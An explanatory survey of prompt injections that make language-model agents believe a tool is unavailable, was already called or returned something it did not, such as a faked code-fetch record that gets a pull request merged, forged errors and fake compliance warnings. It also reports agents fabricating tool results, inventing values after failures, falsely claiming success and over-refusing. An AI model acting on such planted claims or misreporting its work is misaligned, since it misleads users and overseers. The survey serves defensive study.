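# Prompt injections that make a language-model agent believe a tool is unavailable or has already answered

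## How a language-model agent calls tools and keeps track of them

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop, where it can call tools (search an inbox, run a command, merge code) and read what they return. The tools run in ordinary software around the model, known as the harness. The model only reads and writes text, so it learns which tools it has, which it has called and what they returned from the text the harness passes to it. Anyone who can add words to that text can misinform the model about its tools. They may insert a false claim that a working tool is broken, or a fake record of a call that never happened. The agent may then skip a call it needed, switch to another tool, or act on a result that no tool produced.

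Planting such text is a form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes both attacks to mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context. For an agent, the context is all the text the model reads at a given step: instructions, user messages, tool descriptions, and earlier calls and results.

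### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calls tools. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tool definitions, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's message. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens that form either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool, which contains the tool's name and arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model replies to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user message.

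Codex sends the whole history on every round, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the model makes its fortieth call, its information about the first thirty-nine comes from their record in the prompt. Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in. When a long conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, so the model no longer has the full record of its earlier calls.

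When permissions or the working directory change during a run, the Codex harness leaves the earlier messages alone and appends a new one that describes the change. Bolin explains that keeping the opening unchanged lets the server reuse earlier computation. Genuine information about what the agent can and cannot do therefore sometimes arrives partway through a run, so a model cannot dismiss a notice merely because it contradicts an earlier message.

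### One stream of tokens

Programmers handle the context as a list of separate, labelled items, but the model receives it as a single stream of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this stream contains user messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A chat template, which is a fixed set of formatting rules, turns the list into the stream. It marks where each message starts and stops, and gives it a role, which is a label for the speaker such as user, assistant (the model itself) or tool.

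Those boundary marks are special tokens, vocabulary entries that only the template is supposed to insert. If a web page contains the characters that spell out such a mark, the tokenizer (the program that converts text to tokens) should break them into several ordinary tokens, as it would any other text.

Harmony, the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, shows the parts in place. Take a user who asks about the weather in San Francisco:

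- The stream opens with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date.
- A developer message follows, with the application's instructions and the definition of a weather function, including comments that explain its arguments.
- The user's question comes next, under the user role.
- The model writes some reasoning and then a message addressed to the weather function, with the city as its argument. It closes that message with a special token that signals a call, and the serving software stops generating.
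- The harness runs the function and adds a message whose role is the function's own name and whose content is the weather report. Generation resumes from there.

A message's role also determines its priority when instructions conflict. A gpt-oss model is supposed to follow system messages first, then developer, user, assistant, and tool messages, in that order. This ranking applies only to instructions. An agent normally learns what a tool returned from the tool message, and it would be useless if it discounted that information.

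If the special tokens are intact, a model can in principle easily find the true speaker of any passage by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a very small network could do this, although real models don't do it reliably.

Whether the special tokens are intact depends on how the operator has set up the server. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that vLLM, a common program for serving models, turns marker text inside a tool result into the real special token. The standard remedy is a setting in Hugging Face's tokenizers that encodes such text as ordinary tokens, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. They found that the setting does not cover the tokens that mark tool calls or tool output in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations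 used by the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Their finding applies to models that operators host themselves; some hosted services reject marker strings in user content.

Special tokens separate only whole messages. Inside a tool result, delimiters such as braces, quotation marks, colons and line breaks mark where one record or field ends and the next begins. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, distinguish three levels of delimiters in an agent's context: those that separate one tool call and its response from the next, those that separate objects within a response, such as two emails, and those that separate fields within an object, such as an email's sender and body. A conventional parser applies the format's rules to determine where an email's body ends, but a model interprets the same text probabilistically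 and may reach a different answer.

### An exact record and an inferred one

Tool state is the set of facts about which tools exist and work, which ones the agent has called, and what they returned. The harness has an exact record of these facts. Codex gives every call an identifier and attaches the same identifier to the output, so a program can look up whether a given call ran. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a "session", an append-only log of events, outside the model's context. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log covers every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

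In the ordinary loop, the model cannot look up the record of tool calls, so it infers what has happened from the text in its context. (Saying that a model "believes" a tool has run means that it writes its next step as it would if the tool had run.) The inference is usually right because the text usually matches the record. But text can change what the model infers without changing the record.

The reliance on text is hard to remove because real failures also reach the model as text, and a model that ignored every written report of a broken tool would handle those failures worse. In Anthropic's service, when the container running the agent's code dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool-call error and the model decides whether to retry. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools on outside servers, works similarly. Under Model Context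 Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool use, a failed call returns a result with an error flag and a plain-language explanation, which the harness should show to the model so that it can correct itself. A call to a tool that does not exist produces an "unknown tool" error, which the harness may also pass on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now gives the model more to keep track of. In July 2026 the project, which counts close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, removed sessions from the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. To keep track of a basket across calls, a shopping tool returns an identifier as text, and the model has to copy it into its later calls. State that used to be held in the connection is therefore now in the model's context. The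 project's maintainers prefer this arrangement because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools.

The harness's record is exact only about which call it made, to which server, and what text came back. It does not show whether that text is true. The harness's list of tools is also only as accurate as the server's last answer, since MCP lets servers change the list over time and lets clients reuse a stored copy for a period that the server sets.

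### A pull request, step by step

A harmless task shows where an agent relies on what it has inferred about the state of its tools. An outside contributor to a software project proposes a code change by opening a pull request, which contains a written description and the changed code. Choi and colleagues trace what happens when a developer asks a coding agent to review pull request 23 and merge it if it passes. They found that three widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) all handle this request with one tool that returns the description and another that returns the code. The last row below follows from the loop itself.

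| Step | What happens | What the model has to believe about tool state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user makes the request; the model calls the description tool | The description tool exists and works |
| 2 | The harness adds the description to the context; the model calls the code tool | Only the description call has run, the code is still unread, and the code tool works |
| 3 | The harness adds the code; the model reviews it | This text is what the code tool returned for this pull request |
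| 4 | The model calls for a merge, or declines | The code it reviewed came from a real call; merging is possible |
| 5 | The harness adds the outcome; the model reports to the user | The merge call ran and succeeded |

At step 2, the harness could determine without using the description that the agent has made one call, and that it wasn't for the code. The model has to infer this from text, and the text it has just read is a stranger's description of their own work. Choi and colleagues exploit this with a fake record of the code call.

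The plain loop does not use the information the harness has. It runs whichever call the model writes, and a request to merge is valid even if no request for the code came before it. By default, all three agents ask the user to approve shell commands, so a person may have to approve the merge before it happens. However, the order of the steps depends on how the model interprets the context.

### Two attackers

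In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and never talks to the agent directly. Two kinds of attacker with different powers can do this.

Choi and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker is an outsider who can write only content that a tool later fetches. The agent, its tools and the services behind them are all uncompromised. The attacker cannot change the system's instructions or the user's request, but can post a comment, send an email or open a pull request. They also assume that the attacker knows the data format the agent uses. This access is easy to get because, as Willison observes, an agent that reads email is open to anyone who can send one. The attacker's text always arrives inside a genuine tool result, in a field meant for outsiders' text, so to pass for anything else it has to appear to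 come from a different source.

A malicious tool publisher is in a stronger position than an attacker who controls only a web page. Under MCP, the server supplies a tool's name, description, results and error messages, so the publisher can make false statements about its own tool that arrive through the proper channel with the proper label. In the pull-request task, a malicious code tool could return harmless code when the actual change is harmful, and the harness's log would accurately record that false result. Harmony also places function definitions in the developer message, which outranks the user's message, so a publisher's tool description can rank higher in the context than any text from a web page.

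The standard acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it. Its overview tells implementers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Servers can also label a tool, for instance as one that only reads data or one that may destroy it, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that these labels are hints and may be inaccurate. Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named "search", and the harness must tell them apart. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, and each new source is another publisher to trust.

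A publisher's special position covers only its own tools. To make the agent believe that someone else's tool is unavailable, the publisher has to make a claim about a tool it does not control, much as the outsider does.

### AgentDojo and its measures

Many experiments in this field run on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated setting in which researchers can attack agents without harming anyone. It has four environments (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking), with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment yields 629 security cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. The benchmark uses code to score each outcome,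 chiefly by inspecting the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Two measures recur in the literature. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks it, here out of 97. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, here out of 629, though other studies use other denominators. Neither measure means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both, and a weak model may resist an attack only because it isn't capable of carrying it out. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effect.

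Each attacker goal in the original suite is a sequence of tool calls that the agent should make. If a false belief about a tool only makes the agent skip a call, the attack would not count as a success unless researchers wrote a new goal and a new check for it. It might show up as lower utility under attack, but only if the missing call changed the outcome of the user's task.

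## What the injected text falsifies, and how this differs from giving orders

An attack on tool state gives the agent false information about its tools, such as that one is unavailable or has already answered, and the agent then makes mistakes while doing what the user asked. This can work without giving the agent any order. Descriptions of prompt injection usually focus on planted orders, such as an instruction in an email to forward confidential messages.

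### Three beliefs and the errors that follow

An attacker can falsify three beliefs about a tool:

- Whether the tool is available. An agent that wrongly believes a tool is missing or broken omits the call or substitutes another tool. Substitution is especially useful to an attacker who publishes the substitute.
- Whether the agent has called it. An agent that wrongly believes it has already made a call omits it. The reverse is also possible: an agent that loses track of a payment it has made may pay twice.
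- What the tool returned. The agent acts on an invented result, for instance by approving code on the strength of a test that never ran.

One piece of text can falsify more than one of these. In the pull-request attack Choi and colleagues demonstrated, the planted description imitates both the tool call that fetches the code and its result. The agent skips the real call because it seems to have run already, and merges the pull request because the fake result shows harmless code.

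Agents also form such beliefs without an attacker. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes tool responses made up by the model and calls to nonexistent tools among the failures worth testing. In an attack, an outsider chooses the falsehood and so has some influence over which call the agent skips.

The usual way of analysing these attacks doesn't suit omissions well. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attacker as needing a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). Skipping a check doesn't itself involve a sink, so the harm comes from a later action, such as the merge, that would have been fine if the agent had run the check.

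### The formal contrast

Choi and colleagues define the difference between planted orders and planted data by treating the model as a function M, which takes the context as input and produces the agent's tool calls and final answer. In slightly simplified notation, the symbols are:

- I, the instructions: the system prompt, which usually includes the tool descriptions, and the user's request.
- T, the trusted data: whatever the tool or the agent generates by its own logic. In an email tool's result, this covers the field names, the message identifier and the sender's address. In the record of the run, it covers the name of the tool behind each result.
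- U, the untrusted data: whatever an outsider can set, such as an email's subject and body.
- A, the attacker's text. U‖A means that A sits inside U.

A successful instruction injection then satisfies

M(I, T, U‖A) ≈ M(I‖A, T, U)

and a successful agent data injection satisfies

M(I, T, U‖A) ≈ M(I, T‖A, U)

where ≈ means that the two outputs are almost the same. The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker can write only to U in either case. The right-hand sides describe a context the attacker could not have produced, and the definitions classify an attack by which of these contexts the agent's behaviour matches.

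The body of an email might contain an order to forward confidential messages. If the agent forwards them, it behaves as if the order were part of its instructions. The body might instead imitate a second email, with Alice's address in the sender field. If the user has asked the agent to deal with Alice's messages and the agent acts on this one, it behaves as if the email tool had returned a message from Alice.

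The user's task stays in place in the second case because I is the same on both sides of the equation. The agent still has the user's full request, with no competing instruction, but carries it out on false data. In the pull-request attack, the user asked for a review and a merge, and the agent reviews false data and merges. A monitor that only compares the agent's actions with the user's request would flag little.

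The scheme sorts text by who generated it, which doesn't correspond neatly to tool state. The list of tools falls under I, the record of calls under T, and much of what the tools return under U. *Twin Agent* (2026) instead divides the context into a trusted region for tool definitions and verified facts about the environment, an untrusted region for tool outputs, and a separate history of the agent's own reasoning and actions. This division suits tool state better because the belief about availability depends mainly on the trusted region, the belief about past calls on the history, and the belief about results on the untrusted region.

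### Where a plain false sentence belongs

A web page might falsely state that the search tool is offline. The statement doesn't give an order or imitate a record. The model may correctly recognize it as a stranger's claim and still believe it.

Choi and colleagues distinguish a similar case from their own attack. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined résumés containing hidden text and separated commands to the screening model from "data injection", such as concealed skills or made-up experience. Real applicants overwhelmingly preferred made-up experience to commands. Choi and colleagues note that the screening model correctly treats this material as untrusted data. *Conartist* (2026), a system for testing agents that operate computers, uses a better term for such text, "deceptive premise", meaning task-relevant information that misleads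 the agent and plausibly connects the user's task to the attacker's next step. A false statement in plain words that a tool is unavailable is a deceptive premise about the tool's state.

The equations alone cannot always distinguish a deceptive premise from an agent data injection. If a model skips the search whether it reads the sentence on a web page or in a genuine notice from the harness, its output is the same in both cases, so the second equation holds even though the model did not mistake one source for the other. To find out whether the disguise matters, an experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change how it is presented.

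Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, ran such a comparison with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code for a named item or abstain, and the context contained a record with the wrong code. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the record was a tool result, and in 60 of 60 when it was ordinary text. In an earlier version, the tool result had seemed more influential: the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message did. Adding fields that marked the tool result as unchecked did not reduce this (15 of 24).

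These results are limited evidence of gullibility, because the instructions told the model to treat the records as available context and nothing in the conversation contradicted them. The ordinary text also appeared in the user's turn, which is a better position for an attacker than a web page. In a separate run with a checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. The experiment still shows that a false statement can mislead the model without imitating a tool result, at least when the task presents the statement as relevant and the model cannot check it.

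This distinction matters for monitoring. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a prompt-injection monitor, uses written rules that mostly look for instructions, requests and directives in untrusted text, and a bare report that a tool is down contains none of these.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

A search provider's status page that correctly reports an outage may use exactly the words an attacker would plant. The page is not an attack because its claim is true, but the agent cannot tell that from the wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe the same difficulty for orders. An instruction in a document to send off a report is mere content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injection together with the user's task and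 the system around it. For a claim about a tool, the state of the tool also matters. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about commands, whose text does not reveal whether their source is authentic.

The status page also shows that "available" can mean either that the tool is offered to the agent or that the service behind it works. Software can check whether the tool is offered. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) reports a test on OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, in which a server removed a small arithmetic tool partway through a run. A call through the tool's saved definition then failed, a report file from earlier in the run remained readable, and calls succeeded again once the server restored the tool. A tool list can't show that a listed service has stopped working, and the status page may be the first place that information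 appears.

A page that simply tells the agent not to call a tool gives an order, which is neither true nor false. If the agent obeys, this is an instruction injection, although an unusual one because the agent does less than it should. An attacker can often get the same omission by supplying a reason instead. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted fabricated compliance warnings in documents and other material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks, and counted the tasks that an agent completed without the warning but failed with it. These made up 21.6% of the tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and 9.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the prompt also told the agent to put caution first, the shares rose to 64.7%, 41.2% and 86.3%.

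These warnings were about the action, not the state of a tool, so they are only analogous to the attacks covered here. Still, they suggest that orders and claims are less distinct in practice than in theory. In a smaller comparison, Xiao described the same legal restriction either in warning language or as plain facts. DeepSeek held back in all seven tasks with the warning language and in none with the plain facts. The other two models showed the same tendency, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the pattern did not consistently recur in a second environment.

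A forged error message is easier to classify. The planted text imitates the record of a failed call, so it falsifies the call history and the result, and the agent infers on its own that the tool is unavailable. If the agent takes the imitation for a real record, this is agent data injection, even though the content may be the same as in the plain false sentence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the response explicitly signals it, so an agent that believes a forged error will probably mislead the user in good faith by saying that the tool is down.

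### A real tool that returns false results

In the last hard case, the agent calls a tool and the tool returns false content. All three beliefs about tool state are still correct: the tool was available, the agent called it, and it returned what the log shows.

The formal contrast doesn't cover dishonest tools, since Choi and colleagues assume that tools are honest. A dishonest tool can write straight into T, so the model has no boundary to misread. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for tool-using agents, likewise excludes from its threat model any tool provider that itself writes an attacker's values into the fields that identify people and accounts.

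Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this situation directly in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. Their software, POTEMKIN, intercepts and alters what an agent's tools return. It issues no commands, and the agent has no independent source to consult. They ran more than 11,000 tasks on agents built on five models, mostly from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.

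In one group of experiments, the agents judged whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true, using a search tool that returned ten passages. Excluding runs in which the agent abstained, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong with clean results. That share rose to 40.2% when the researchers planted false text in one passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal, citation-heavy ones (42.4%) or informal, hedged ones (36.9%).

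In the other group, agents searched a frozen copy of a real citation network in which the researchers had planted fake papers that cited one another in loops. Agents entered these loops in 59.1% of runs, and in those runs they spent about 55% of their steps through the network on fake papers. No agent entered a loop when there were no fake papers. Llama-3 had by far the lowest entry rate, 5.6%, but only because it barely used the tools. It followed references properly in just 8 of 450 runs and entered a loop in 7 of them.

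Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the study on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, with 100 scenarios per model. When half the passages were false, these models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 26.3%, but still entered 58% of the loops. On average, the newer models entered 72.7% of the loops, the same as the four older models that used the tools. Newer models therefore seem better at resisting false content, but no better at noticing when references lead nowhere.

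An agent that sees five false passages out of ten and has no other source has little basis for a correct verdict. The numbers on wrong verdicts therefore measure how much an agent depends on its tools, rather than how confused it is about what those tools did. The loops cause an error that the three beliefs do not, because they lead the agent to make a long run of genuine but worthless calls.

A tool that works correctly can do similar damage by fetching a false document. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports, and found that one misleading document raised the average rate at which they adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Adding more misleading documents did not consistently raise the rate further.

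### Which source to accept for what

The hard cases suggest that an agent should ask what a source is in a position to know, rather than whether it is trustworthy in general. For tool state, that gives roughly the following.

| Question | What settles it | What outside text can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the agent have this tool? | The harness's current tool list | Nothing |
| Does the tool work at the moment? | A real call and what comes back | A reason to test it, or to expect trouble |
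| Has the agent called it? | The harness's log | Nothing |
| What did it return? | The output logged under that call's identifier | Nothing |
| Is what it returned true? | A second source independent of the tool | Possibly that second source |

Models do not weigh text this way by default. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file, although the agent comes across all of these files while working. Ranking instructions by their source, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* does, doesn't solve the problem either, because a report that search is offline is not an instruction, and the rank of its source does not make it true.

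However, outside text is sometimes right about outages, including some that the harness has not detected. A tool may report success while doing nothing, or return old data with no error. Chang and colleagues warn that untrusted sources may hold information the task needs, so blocking all their influence can make the agent worse at its job.

For most tools, the agent can treat an outside report as a reason to check. If a page says that search is offline, the agent can run a search. If the report is true, the only loss is one failed call, which the harness records itself. If it is false, the agent has made the call the attacker wanted it to skip. There is some evidence that agents can work like this. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) told agents that no other records depended on an item, a claim they could check with a search. Stating the claim made them more selective, because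 they treated it as something to check, and the newest models never acted on a false one.

Xiao tested a similar policy against the fabricated warnings. Agents had to confirm a warning against authoritative records or the underlying content before holding back, and they received labels showing how far to trust each source. On 15 document tasks, DeepSeek completed 27%, GPT-5.4 33% and Gemini 13% under the cautious prompt. Under the checking policy, DeepSeek and Gemini completed 100% and GPT-5.4 completed 73%. Forging the labels had little effect as long as the authoritative records stayed intact. However, the experiment started with correct labels, which a real system would have to produce itself. In a second environment, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

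Calling a tool to check a warning about it is a bad idea when the call itself could cause the harm described. If a status page warns that a payment service is charging customers twice, a trial payment could charge the user twice. The agent should instead look for confirmation that doesn't require a payment, such as a notice fetched from the provider's known address, or ask the user. An attacker can exploit this caution to delay a payment, but a delay is usually easier to fix than a duplicate charge.

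## How agents misuse tools when nobody interferes

Even when nobody is attacking them, agents skip tool calls, make pointless ones and report results they never obtained. So an experimenter who sees one of these errors in an attacked run can't assume the attack caused it. Five errors are common, and each looks different in the harness's log.

| Error | Example | What the harness's log contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
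| Calling a tool that does not exist | The agent requests a weather function that nobody gave it | A rejected call |
| Omitting a needed call | The agent approves code without fetching it | No entry for the call |
| Making a needless call | The agent runs a search for the capital of Australia | A valid call that adds nothing |
| Claiming a call that never ran | The agent reports that the tests pass without running them | No entry, although the answer relies on one |
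| Inventing a value after a failed call | The agent states a bank balance after the tool returned nothing usable | A call whose output lacks the value |

The term "tool hallucination" covers several of these errors, and studies differ on which ones they count, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### Missing tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models admit that they lack the tool a request needs. They prepared requests, such as one for the current time in a particular village, for 296 tools and checked that only the matching tool could supply the answer. The model had no tools in one test and a single irrelevant tool in another, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged the responses and counted a hallucination if the tested model made up a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

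Every model hallucinated more often with an irrelevant tool than with no tools. The rate rose from 34.8% to 54.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 62.5% to 99.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the newer Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode switched off, it rose from 4–5% to 36–47%. The increase may occur because the presence of a tool suggests that the user expects a call, but the requests in the two tests also differed in wording.

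Training the model to reason raised these rates sharply. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, on tasks that required it to reason before calling tools. Its hallucination rate rose to 90.2% with no tools and 100% with an irrelevant tool. When they kept the data, reward and settings the same but dropped the reasoning step, the rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both rates, so the model wasn't just learning to call tools at every opportunity. It could still follow instructions in general, as its scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than three points.

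This comparison suggests that the reasoning step matters more than the reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The model trained without reasoning also learned the task much less well, scoring 0.28, compared with 0.45 with reasoning and 0.22 before any training, so some of the gap in hallucination may reflect how much each model learned. Also, in the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models told them to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged a call.

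Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given only lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers cut the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's task score from 0.45 to 0.34. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current commercial agents behave.

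### Tools that are present but unneeded

A tool can also stop a model from answering a question that doesn't require the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without any tool, but 63.5% when they were offered a tool from the same subject area that couldn't answer the question, such as a lookup for current astronomical data.

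Needless calls explain only part of the drop in correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in 7.8% of cases, yet its correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. Without a tool it could identify an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a tool's scope as a limit on what they are allowed to answer.

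They tested this explanation by adding a short instruction to the prompt saying that tools are optional and don't restrict which questions the model may answer. The last column below comes from a different set of 500 questions, which the model was meant to answer using the tool.

| Model | Correct with no tool | Correct with unneeded tool | Correct with unneeded tool and instruction | Use of a needed tool, before and after the instruction |
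| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% |

The instruction recovered most of the lost answers, which supports the explanation. But it also made two models skip tools they were supposed to use. GPT-OSS 20B, which hadn't needed the instruction, skipped 5.6% of these calls before it and 27.6% after. Its accuracy on those questions fell less, from 84.6% to 79.8%, probably because a model can do some of the tasks, such as converting units, without a tool.

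Conversation history also affects whether models answer. When a successful call to the tool preceded the question, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost because of the unneeded tool, but lost 232 others. Whether an agent answers or calls a tool can therefore change between runs for reasons unrelated to an attacker.

### Calls that never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted how often agents report a tool's result without running any tool. The paper, which revises an April 2026 study and withdraws several of its claims, covers 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs with a fabricated result ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds, because Gurram's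 counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

The harness caused much of this. It prompted the model to write its tool calls and its final answer as labelled lines of text, and it didn't stop the model from writing both at once. When a response contained both, the harness ended the run without making the call, and the user received the model's guess about what the tool would return. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool. OpenAI's Harmony format avoids this problem because generation stops after each call.

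The same model can behave differently when the format for tool calls changes. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its built-in format for function calls. Gurram expects a built-in format, or a harness that stops generation after each call, would remove much of the fabrication. Whether the tools are simulated or real seems to matter less. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models and 320 pairs of runs, the models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

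In principle, this is the easiest of the five errors to catch, because software can compare the answer with the harness's log or with signed records of tool calls. Someone who reads only the final answer may miss it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram checked its answers for words from a reference text, because an answer about the weather in Mumbai mentions Mumbai whether or not the agent looked up the weather. The same runs scored 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and values instead.

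### Values invented after a failed call

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up exact values, such as account balances, when every tool call ran but returned a faulty, unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value that the result couldn't support or blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

None of these cases involved an announced failure, such as a server error or a timeout. The dishonest share was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, and 23.3% when the value was garbled. These numbers include cases where the model passed on the placeholder or the garbled text as the answer, which is less likely to mislead a user than an invented balance.

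Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in more realistic tasks, with actual files, databases and a local web server. They tested four agents, built on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2,100 runs with a planned tool fault. In 17.3% of these runs, the agent ended by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when the data was incomplete. In one case the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

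To test whether the content of the result was the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only the result. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it stated explicitly that the data was unavailable. An ambiguous result is therefore one cause of fabrication. But the 16.0% rate shows that an explicit failure message doesn't guarantee an honest answer when the agent has several steps left and can try other routes.

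Pressure from the user may also matter. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a visibly failed tool call, then asked for a reply. The models wrongly claimed success in 22.8% of replies; the rates for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were 25% and 34%. In the first three models tested, which included these two, false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user forced a choice between answers (85%) or wanted the failure concealed, and were close to zero for neutral requests. Each kind of pressure came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

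An agent can also make up the missing result. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that respond to broken tools and inaccessible files by, for example, making up a file and claiming they downloaded it.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* audited nine agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding an instruction to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. With an instruction to verify the result but no declaration, the share was 4.5% when the new instruction replaced the original one to rely on the tool, and 6.5% when it supplemented it. The declaration probably helps because a prompt that only asks for an answer gives the model no acceptable way to report that there isn't one. Zhu and colleagues reduced false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%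 by using a reply form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action.

Every task in both experiments involved a failure, so neither shows how often the extra wording would make a model reject a good result. An instruction also doesn't help much when the agent hasn't noticed the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed about the same with incomplete data (38% before, 40% after).

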